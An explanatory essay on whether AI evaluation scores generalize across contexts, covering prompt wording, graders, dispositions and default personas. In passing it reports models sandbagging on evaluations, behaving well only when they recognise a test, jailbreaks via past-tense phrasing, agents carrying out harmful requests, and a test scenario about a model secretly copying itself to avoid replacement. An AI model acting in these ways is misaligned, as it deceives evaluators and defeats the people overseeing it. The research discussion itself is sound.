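# Whether AI evaluation results generalize when model behavior always depends on context

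## Language models, contexts and evaluations

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it inputs, recording its outputs and scoring them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a model, and that regulators have begun to treat the results as their main evidence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text only in response to some input, and the text changes with the input. Any score therefore comes from particular inputs, while the people relying on it mostly care about others. The problem of generalization in AI evaluation is how far results on tested inputs support claims about untested ones.

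### How a model turns a context into a response

A language model works on tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The model thereby defines a probability distribution over whole responses:

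p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The context c is everything the model receives before it responds, and an empty prompt is also a context. The response y consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the vertical bar means "given".

Training sets these probabilities in two stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, which give it a broad base of information. Post-training refines the resulting base model, for instance by rewarding responses that people prefer. A released version's learned parameters normally stay fixed, so differences in its output come from the context and the random choice of tokens.

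A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigned to it. At lower temperatures, it picks the more likely tokens more often, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one.

### What the context contains

The text a user types is often a small part of c. In a chat product, the context opens with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that usually comes from the company deploying the model. The conversation so far and the user's latest message follow, along with any files or search results the product adds. According to the documentation page *System prompts*, Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps for its Claude models start every conversation with such a prompt, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually.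 Anthropic revises the prompt periodically, but the revisions do not apply when developers call the model from their own software. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. So the same model runs under different system prompts in different chats, and an outside tester can copy only some of them.

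Agents are models that pursue a task by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and their contexts are longer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays out what OpenAI's coding agent sends to its model. Ahead of the user's request come:

- a system message, the definitions of the available tools, and general instructions for the model
- a description of the agent's permissions, such as which folders it may write to and whether it has network access
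- any standing instructions from the developer or user
- the current folder and the type of command shell

The model then either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests one, Codex runs the tool, appends the request and the tool's output to the context, and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the user sees a final message. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far.

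A large change to a model's context can leave its evaluation scores unchanged. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This finding covers only what those evaluations measure. For example, the old prompt instructed the model to write no comments in its code by default, and the new one instructs it to match the commenting style of the surrounding code. A test that checks only whether the code runs would not detect a change in the comments.

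### The same prompt twice

The same prompt can produce different responses because the software draws tokens at random. Responses often vary even at temperature 0, which should remove this randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a main experiment in which an open Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers traced the variation to the server, which processes many users' requests in batches. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which changes the totals very slightly. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results,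 all 1,000 responses were identical.

All of that variation occurs within one context. If the prompt asks about a different physicist, the distribution p(y | c) changes, and rerunning the Feynman prompt can't show how. For agents, variation within a context is slightly harder to separate from a change of context, because a random choice at one step, such as which file to open, becomes part of the context at the next. A tester can handle this by treating the starting conditions as c and the entire run as y.

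### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* supplies a working vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a trial. A grader, which may be a piece of code, another model or a person, scores the attempt. In the notation above, the task supplies c, the trial draws a response y, and the grader returns g(c, y), which equals 1 if the behavior of interest appears and 0 if it does not. The conditional rate is the probability that the model shows the behavior in context c:

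r(c) = Σ p(y | c) × g(c, y), summed over all possible responses y

Testers cannot observe r(c) directly, so they estimate it by running several trials and taking the fraction in which the behavior appears. With three trials, that fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the estimate for any single task is crude.

An evaluation score depends on the grader as well as the model. An agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader that looks only at the closing message would pass the run, while one that checks the database would fail it. Anthropic also describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better result for the user, which the test counted as a failure. More generally, Kaur points out that the harm rate observed in a safety test depends on the model, the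 procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (what kind of misuse the tester has in mind) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

Finally, the tester combines the results into a summary score, usually an average over tasks. An average hides how performance varies between tasks. A model with r(c) of 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half scores 70%, and so does a model with 0.7 on every task. The choice of summary matters even for a single task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials. Anthropic recommends the first measure for agents that face customers, who expect them to work every time, and the second for tools where one working solution is enough.

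The two kinds of variation also affect how much an average can tell anyone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Each score then splits into a mean for that question, which is r(c) when the grader gives only 0 or 1, and a random remainder. If a test has n contexts and k trials in each, the sampling variance of its average is

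(variance of r(c) between contexts + average variance within a context ÷ k) ÷ n

Extra trials reduce only the within-context term. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle language-teaching tasks, differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the total variance, with 1,000 tasks and three runs of each. Adding tasks would therefore have made the result more precise, while adding reruns would have helped very little. A large share is unsurprising because the tasks cover twelve competencies, and the share may differ on other benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST (2026), compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On problems about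 logical validity, the pattern was reversed, a difference that could not be seen from the averages.

### Capability and propensity

Evaluations measure either capability, which is what a model can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks and is monotonic, meaning that more of it never hurts. It defines a propensity as a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviors, such as sycophancy, stereotyping or extraversion. The definition quoted in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) is similar but adds stylistic preferences and value alignment. Propensities need not be monotonic. For example, an agent managing someone's savings can be too cautious or too reckless, and the right amount of risk aversion depends on the job.

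In terms of r(c), a capability test measures roughly how high the success rate goes when the context supplies clear instructions, suitable tools and every reason to try. A propensity test measures the rate when the context leaves the model free to do something else. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on evaluations than in other contexts, which is called sandbagging, so a low score on a capability test can reflect a propensity. A low score can also reflect a bad test. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model.

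Evaluation results are harder to generalize for propensities than for capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* criticizes existing tests for reducing behavior to one score that depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. Many of those situations are also hypothetical, so evaluators ask the model what it would do instead of giving it a choice that has consequences.

### From tested to untested contexts

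In machine learning, "generalization" usually refers to how well a trained model handles data absent from its training. In evaluation, the word can refer to an inference people make from a model's behavior in tested contexts to its behavior in untested ones. The rest of this report uses the word in this second sense.

Some of these inferences extend only from a test's questions to similar ones. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because the test's questions are only a sample of that population. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs could differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population. A buyer who picks the higher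 scorer in such a pair may be relying on a difference that comes only from which questions were sampled.

Generalizing from test results to real use is harder, because the contexts there may not resemble the test questions at all. Kaur lists three requirements. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise. Its inputs must represent deployment inputs. And good performance must reflect something beyond the particular items tested, so that passing is evidence of safety rather than of having learned to pass. More data helps with the first requirement but much less with the other two, because adding more items from the wrong contexts doesn't make the sample representative.

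Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment results to predict reliably how a system performs after deployment. In one of their examples, researchers fine-tuned (trained further) models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. This example compares different models rather than different contexts, but it shows that benchmarks can fail to distinguish models that behave quite differently elsewhere. In medicine, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions, though that total doesn't show how common the bad responses were. The evidence in the review dates from before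 December 2025, and newer models may well do better on either count, but inferring their behavior in deployment from benchmark results would still require separate evidence.

### How often, which model, and whether ever

How much support it needs depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of responses to ordinary requests and in 60% of responses to some unusual kind of request, while a rival does so in 5% of responses to both. (The numbers are invented.)

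How often a behavior occurs overall is the average of r(c), weighted by how often each context comes up. Statisticians would call this prevalence. The first model gives dangerous advice about 2.6% of the time if unusual requests make up 1% of use, and 7.8% of the time if they make up 10%, even though the model itself is the same.

*Which model does it more?* The first model is safer when 1% of requests are unusual, but its rival is safer when 10% are. A ranking can be correct even when the estimates of prevalence are badly wrong, for example if a test exaggerates every model's rate by the same factor. But it can also reverse when the mix of contexts changes, as in this case.

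*Can it occur at all?* The literal answer is nearly always yes, since random sampling leaves some tiny probability on almost any string of text. The more useful question is whether r(c) rises to a level that matters in some context, and averages do little to answer it. Kaur points out that one reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, whereas a clean run of tests is almost no evidence about whether some other procedure would succeed when such outputs are rare. The context that produces the output may look unremarkable. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

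## The claim that no context-free behavior exists

Critics of AI evaluations sometimes argue that a model has no behavior apart from its context, so a test shows only what happened in the test. The claim comes in three versions, which need very different evidence:

- The weak version: every output is a response to some context.
- The middle version: no context, including the empty prompt, has a special right to count as the one that shows the model's real behavior.
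- The strong version: no behavioral quantity stays stable enough across contexts for anyone to attribute it to the model.

The weak version of the claim follows from how models work. A model supplies p(y | c), the probability of an output y given a context c, and p(y) is undefined until someone chooses a context or averages over a distribution of contexts, D. The middle version is that no special context c₀ gives the true rate of a behavior, r(c₀), with the rates in all other contexts being departures from it. The strong version is that, for every behavior, r(c) varies so much across contexts that no single figure or narrow range describes the model.

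None of these versions implies the next. If a model behaved identically in every context, the weak and middle versions would be true of it, but the strong version would be false. Behavior can also vary a lot while one condition keeps a special status. People's judgment changes when they drink, but most of us would still treat their sober judgment as their own.

Almost nobody disputes the weak version, though researchers use "context-free" for inputs with no other text around them. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues observed in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) that most tests of models' grammar used a "single context-free sentence" as input. A sentence on its own is still a context, and an unusual one, because sentences in training data nearly always have other text around them.

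In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) defend the middle version. They compared models' stated preferences across several writing tasks and a bare question, and concluded that "*no context* is itself a context rather than an absence of one". They also write that preferences and values are "only well-defined in the context they were assessed in", which leans toward the strong version. But their results count against the strong version, because the models' broad ordering of outcomes barely changed between contexts. The strong version covers every behavioral quantity, so one stable quantity is enough to refute it.

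Waldek Mastykarz comes closest to the strong version in Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026). A model will probably recommend React if asked in an empty chat which web framework to use, but it will recommend Svelte, a rival framework, if asked in a workspace full of Svelte files. Mastykarz concludes that models have only "patterns shaped by context". But he also advises developers to test models in realistic projects, which makes sense only if behavior in one realistic project carries over to similar ones.

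### From "always in a context" to "does not generalize"

Imagine a program that prints "hello" whatever anyone types. The weak version is true of it, yet someone who knew that its output never changes could learn everything about it from one test. So the weak version can't show by itself that evaluations fail to generalize. A fuller argument would run like this:

1. Every output is a response to some context.
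2. The behavior's rate differs materially between the tested contexts and the ones people care about.
3. No known regularity lets the tester predict the rates in those other contexts from the tested ones.
4. The tested contexts are not a representative sample of the ones people care about.
5. So the test result does not support a claim about how often the behavior occurs in the contexts people care about.

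The "hello" program shows why premise 2 is necessary. Premise 3 is necessary because variation can be predictable. If a model answers in whatever language the user writes, its output differs between French and Spanish, but a tester who has tried twenty languages can make a good guess at how it will handle another common one. Without premise 4, the tester could estimate the average rate by sampling real requests at random, even if the rate varied unpredictably from one request to the next. Polls estimate vote shares this way without predicting how any particular person will vote.

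Premises 2 to 4 would support the conclusion without premise 1. Premise 1 only rules out the possibility that a tester could avoid the other premises by measuring the model outside all contexts. The conclusion is only about prevalence, so it doesn't settle how models rank or whether a behavior can occur at all.

Premises 2 to 4 have to be checked for each test. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a similar check for tests that describe a situation and ask the model to judge it or choose what it would do. People who use such tests to judge deployed agents rely on two assumptions. The first, "scaffold-generalization", is that the model's answers carry over to its behavior inside a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, memory and the outside world. The second, "situation-generalization", is that the behavior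 generalizes across the real situations that matter.

One example concerns a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short description in which the company will retire it tomorrow and it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent in the real situation would instead receive a large amount of office data, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a file browser and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself or ask whether it would. The agent would have to work out what the email meant for it, and it could act over many steps instead of picking an answer.

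Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. These results are good evidence for premise 2 but weaker evidence for premise 3, because a consistent difference between chat and agentic behavior would itself be a regularity. For example, if agents always complied with harmful requests at least as often as chat models did, a chat test would give a lower bound on the agents' rate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and describe scaffold-generalization as an open empirical question.

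### Salt, packed glass and the triviality objection

An obvious objection is that the weak version of the claim is trivial, because everything behaves as it does only under some conditions. Salt dissolves only in a liquid, yet salt in a dry jar is still soluble. Philosophers call properties like solubility and fragility dispositions, and an object can have one without ever displaying it. By the same reasoning, a model could have a real tendency to flatter people even though it does so only in response to certain prompts.

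I think this objection succeeds against anyone who treats the weak version as a discovery about language models.

The comparison with solubility doesn't show that AI test results generalize. Chemists can predict how a truckload of salt will behave from a spoonful because solubility has a clear trigger and they understand what causes it. Flattery has many triggers, and nobody has a comparable theory of it.

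Dispositions are hard to define even for simple objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts with Rudolf Carnap's early proposal that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule leaves open whether salt that is never put into water is soluble. Similarly, an evaluator who reports only what happened during a test leaves open how the model would behave in untested conditions. Later philosophers filled this gap with the simple conditional analysis, on which an object has a disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

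That analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material is fragile but would not break if struck, because the packing masks its fragility. A foam dish is not fragile, but it can mimic fragility, because it would break if struck near someone who hates the sound of foam and tears up any dish that makes it.

System prompts can hide a model's tendency or create the appearance of one. Suppose a model readily gives medical advice, and a company's system prompt forbids it. The rate of medical advice in that product may drop to almost zero, but the tendency returns when someone removes the prompt. Conversely, a prompt that orders the model to recommend React would make the model appear to favor React. Tests of these two products could be misleading about the underlying model even if they describe the products accurately.

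It therefore matters whether the disposition is supposed to belong to the model's weights (its learned parameters) or to the whole product. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. Lewis counts the glass as fragile even though it would survive a blow, because it is physically identical to other glasses from the same production line, and exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Two copies of a model's weights are duplicates in this sense, even if one of them runs behind a restrictive system prompt. The prompt masks a disposition of the weights, but the product as a whole may lack that disposition.

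Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder case. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, its bad tendency seems to vanish on inspection. This is closer to a mask than to the sorcerer's glass, because the model's weights don't change, but the mask is inside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can mask its own disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi argues that an object is not fragile if its own makeup would stop it from breaking, while several others reject this view. Someone who agreed with Choi could say that the model has a narrower disposition, to behave badly when it detects no test. Whether we describe the model as having this narrower disposition or a masked general one, r(c) is the same in every context, so the model is equally dangerous.

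A common fix for the conditional analysis is to add "under standard conditions", but this can make the claim empty. If anything that stops a glass from breaking counts as non-standard, then "it would break under standard conditions" means only that it would break unless something stopped it, which is trivially true. A developer would make the same mistake by claiming that a model was honest under normal conditions and then treating every lie as proof that conditions were abnormal. Developers can avoid this by listing the conditions before the test.

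Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, replace the single conditional with a proportion of cases. An object has a disposition to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case settles every causally relevant detail. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that the conditionals involved must be maximally specific. Manley and Wasserman's proposal resembles prevalence, R(D), which averages r(c) over fully specified contexts. It also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another.

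The main difficulty is deciding how to weight the cases, since there may be infinitely many. Evaluators can take weights from records of how people use a model, but the result then describes how the model behaves in that use. Vetter later argues that no privileged subset of triggering conditions determines whether an object has a disposition, which is close to the middle version of the claim, applied to glasses. She concludes that dispositions are about what an object can do, but does not deny that they are real.

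The same reasoning applies to preferences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for a dispositionalist, desiring something means having suitable dispositions "across a variety of actual and possible circumstances". A cook can prefer butter and still use oil for a vegan guest. Likewise, a model that recommends Svelte for a Svelte project might still favor React for new projects, or it might consistently favor whatever the project already uses. The change in answer Mastykarz describes doesn't rule out either preference.

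Variation across contexts can even help identify a mental state. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss the difference between believing something and merely accepting it as a basis for action. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. To find out which of these a model had, a researcher would need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede also mention the view that a person's beliefs come in fragments and that different contexts bring out different ones. On that view, a change of answer would not prove that the model had no beliefs.

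### The fixed function from contexts to responses

Another objection is that a model's fixed weights define a function from contexts to distributions over responses. This function stays the same when the context changes, so something about the model seems to be context-free. *LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) uses functions as a framework for thinking about evaluation.

The claim that no context-free behavior exists is correct, and it is compatible with the weak version. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) held the model, the input and the decoding procedure fixed and varied only the instructions. In one experiment, models judged how two sentences were related, and their judgments changed measurably depending on whether the prompt emphasized agreement, contradiction or uncertainty. Each model was the same function throughout, and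 the experiment evaluated it on different prompts.

Knowing that a function exists doesn't help predict its values, since an erratic model has a fixed function just as a steady one does. Listing all the values is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ contexts of only ten tokens. Testers see a tiny fraction of the function's values, and many different functions would have the same values on that fraction.

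Developers can inspect a model's weights as well as its outputs, which may narrow the possibilities. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, notes that different internal organizations can produce the same output, and argues that approved outputs alone are not enough to establish alignment. Zare asks for evidence that a model's dispositions remain stable when conditions and incentives change. Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods for reading a model's internals can settle such questions without behavioral tests in varied contexts. On either view, general conclusions about a model's behavior don't follow simply from its weights being fixed.

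### One rule, different behavior everywhere

Suppose a model always obeys its system prompt. One company's system prompt tells it to answer only in French, and another's tells it to answer only in English. A grader that checks whether responses are in French records a pass rate of 100% for the first company and 0% for the second, while a grader that checks whether responses follow the system prompt records 100% for both.

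Obedience is therefore context-invariant across these products, while speaking French is not, because their graders, g(c, y), differ. The French grader uses only the response, y, while the obedience grader compares the response with the context, c. A claim that behavior is stable or unstable is incomplete unless it identifies the behavior being graded.

The rate of French can also be averaged across contexts. If the French product handles 30% of conversations, the average rate is 0.3. This average is useful for planning translation services, but it describes neither product and changes with the companies' market shares.

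Both numbers depend on context. The rule "obey the system prompt" doesn't determine what the model does when there is no system prompt. A tester who left out the system prompt might find that the model always answered in English, and would learn nothing about the rule it follows in both products.

With enough ingenuity, a tester can find a rule that fits any set of responses, and "the model does whatever its weights determine" fits all of them. A rule helps testers generalize only if its predictions could fail. Suppose a tester predicts that the model will obey its system prompt, then tries many kinds of system prompt, including ones that conflict with the user's request. If the prediction holds, that is good evidence about how the model will respond to similar prompts. It is not evidence that the model is safe, because a model that obeys every system prompt will also obey a malicious one.

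### Whether the default deserves its status

A model's "default" behavior can mean its response to an empty or minimal prompt, its behavior in the developer's own app with the usual system prompt, or the behavior of the Assistant, the character that post-training favors. Developers choose how a model behaves when nobody gives it special instructions, so the default might seem to be its real behavior, but testing one kind of default does not necessarily test the others.

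The case for minimal prompts is that ordinary prompts constrain the answer. Together AI's *What LLMs think* contrasts a model's "natural behavior" with behavior that instructions induce. To get closer to natural behavior, it uses openings such as "Actually," and "Let's think step by step". These leave the topic open, which is useful for studying what a model tends to write about, but they still give the model information about the context. "Actually," suggests that someone is correcting a previous remark, and "Let's think step by step" suggests a problem to solve. Even an empty prompt often includes a hidden marker that a new document is starting.

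Leaving out information also forces the model to fill it in. Ai2's *Contextualized Evaluations* gives the example of a user who asks for help making pumpkin pie without mentioning dietary restrictions or the number of servings. A model that responds with a recipe has to assume something about both. In the datasets Ai2 examined, 76% of queries were open-ended. A default answer can be a good guess about a typical user, but it still relies on assumptions about the user.

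The Assistant has a better claim to special status because of how models are trained. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, a post from the AI welfare organization Eleos, gives two reasons. Post-training adjusts the model on the text it produces as the Assistant, not on the user's text, and is partly meant to keep the model from slipping into other roles. *On the functional self of LLMs* also describes models settling into "consistent persona basins" during post-training.

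The Eleos post calls an especially strong form of privilege "dominance", in which the Assistant's traits spread into text that other characters are supposed to produce. Its author tested for this informally by having two open models continue the user's side of a conversation. Qwen 3 32B could still write as a human user, including in child-like language. Gemma 4 31B typically either repeated a single word endlessly or switched to answering as the Assistant. The author warns against drawing conclusions about commercial models from these trials.

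The post also describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user's message said the model would get a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced what the model predicted the user would write. The model might instead tend to write "heads" whichever task it is tied to, which researchers could check by swapping the tasks.

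According to the post, if the Assistant is dominant, it is more reasonable to generalize from a few laboratory conversations to the many that users have. The default would then be especially useful for predicting behavior in other contexts. This is compatible with the middle version, because a context can be the best guide to other contexts without being the only one in which the model's behavior is real.

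How well a test of a model's default persona predicts its behavior depends on the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity and found that they stayed in the default persona during coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks. They reliably moved away from it when users made emotionally charged disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. A test of the default persona is therefore better evidence of how a model will handle a coding question than of how it will respond to someone in distress.

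## How wording and format change test scores

Even for a simple factual question, a tester has to pick one of many possible wordings. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning. If prompt sensitivity is high, a test result may not hold even for the same question asked another way.

Researchers mostly measure prompt sensitivity in two ways. One is the spread of a model's scores across prompts, which they report as a standard deviation or as the gap between the best and worst prompt. The other is how far different prompts agree on the ranking of several models. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

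ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (K × (K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two prompts. The correlation is 1 when both prompts put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. With only four models, swapping the top two lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

*AlienBench* (2026), a test of novelty in models' writing, points out that if a rewording shifts every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same. But if several models score within a point of each other, tiny changes in score can reorder them.

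### When a new wording counts as error

Each wording is a different context, so the true conditional rate r(c) can differ between wordings. Whether that difference is an error depends on what the score is meant to describe. The writer of a test question about photosynthesis wants to know whether the model understands photosynthesis, and could just as well have phrased the question differently. If the score depends on the phrasing, it partly reflects the writer's arbitrary choice of words. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) compares different wordings to parallel forms of an exam, which should give a student the same result if they measure the same thing.

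If a company sends every request through one fixed template, the score under that template is the right one to use, and the spread in scores across other templates doesn't matter.

Testers sometimes can't tell whether a rewording preserves the meaning. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave models software tools and asked the same questions in five wordings, one of which requested only the answer. Under that wording, Qwen2.5-72B used a tool in at most 3% of runs, compared with at least 61% under each of the others. The difference looks like measurement error because the correct answer was the same throughout, though a person could reasonably take "only the answer" to mean that no intermediate steps were wanted, in which case the model was following an instruction. A tester who averages over all five wordings implicitly treats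 the difference as measurement error.

### Early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts. They wrote a grammar that generates plausible formats. One format might label the parts of a question "Passage:" and "Answer:", while another might put the labels in capitals or change the spacing and punctuation around them. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

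The largest difference in accuracy between two formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a figure later papers often quote. The median spread was 7.5 points. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. In comparisons of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, when one model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format about 14% of the time.

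In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase task instructions, checked the paraphrases by hand, and evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, totaling 6.5 million instances. Small edits sometimes had large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, at least one pair of instructions produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

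Some of this reshuffling was probably noise, because each instruction was tried on only 100 questions. A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points. Even so, the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

Both studies used graders that could miss a correct answer. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model assigned the right option a higher probability than the other options, regardless of what it would have written. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on the tasks they took from BIG-bench, so a correct answer in an unexpected form scored zero.

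### Replacing the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the variation in scores came from the grading method. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. They graded the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. In the alternative, a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked whether the written response matched the correct answer.

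On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under conventional grading, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judging model graded the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which is too wide for that standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017. Gemma-2 was an extreme case, and another model, Qwen-2, had scores that varied much less under conventional grading.

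Rankings also became more stable, though not equally on every benchmark. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models. For the last column, human graders judged Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark. The column gives the share of questions on which they reached the same verdict under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional grading | Judging model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
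|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma-2 answered 48% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Hua and colleagues interpret the human grading as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. That is fair for average scores but harder to accept for individual answers. The measure is strict, since one differing result in twelve counts as inconsistency, and a model that is guessing will easily switch between options. Still, a user who asks such a question only once can't tell whether rewording it would have changed the answer.

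When Hua and colleagues added three proprietary models, the correlation on GPQA Diamond rose to 0.90, probably because the gaps between weak and strong models were too large for changes in wording to reverse.

A judging model isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional grader used algebra software to recognize equivalent expressions. The rank correlation was 0.96 whether this grader or a judging model scored the answers.

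Grading a model by the probability it assigns to each answer option partly measures how familiar the wording is, because models assign higher probability to phrases that resemble their training data. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of the same documents, so that both had access to the same knowledge. On ARC-Easy, the English model was 5.3 points ahead when graded by probability, but the two models scored 33.1% and 33.2% when they had to write out their answers. Janeiro and colleagues reduced the gap in probability-based scores to less than a point by writing several versions of every option, including the wrong ones, and scoring each option by its most probable version.

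How much the grading method affects results depends on the task. For questions about graphs (networks of connected points), Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared reading a model's choice from the first token of its response with reading it after a line marked "ANSWER:". For each pair of models, they measured how much the accuracy gap varied across wordings. The median variation was 25 points with the first method and 5 with the second. On questions about molecules and music, switching methods made almost no difference.

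### The judge's own prompt

The wording of a judging model's instructions might also affect its verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of the judge's prompt. In one version, for example, the judge had to decide whether a response was "understandable", and in another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They used five models as judges, with five versions of each prompt.

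Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeated runs with an identical prompt reached 0.89. With reworded prompts, the average across judges was between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on what they were judging. Human raters who received the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

The effect on rankings varied widely. When judges scored the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the positions of the four ranked models changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. With the MT-Bench judging prompt, which asks for an overall score out of ten, the ranking never changed on a set of everyday dialogues and changed in 10% of comparisons on another set of dialogues. Yet MT-Bench had one of the lowest kappas, 0.28, so unreliable individual scores can still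 produce a stable ranking.

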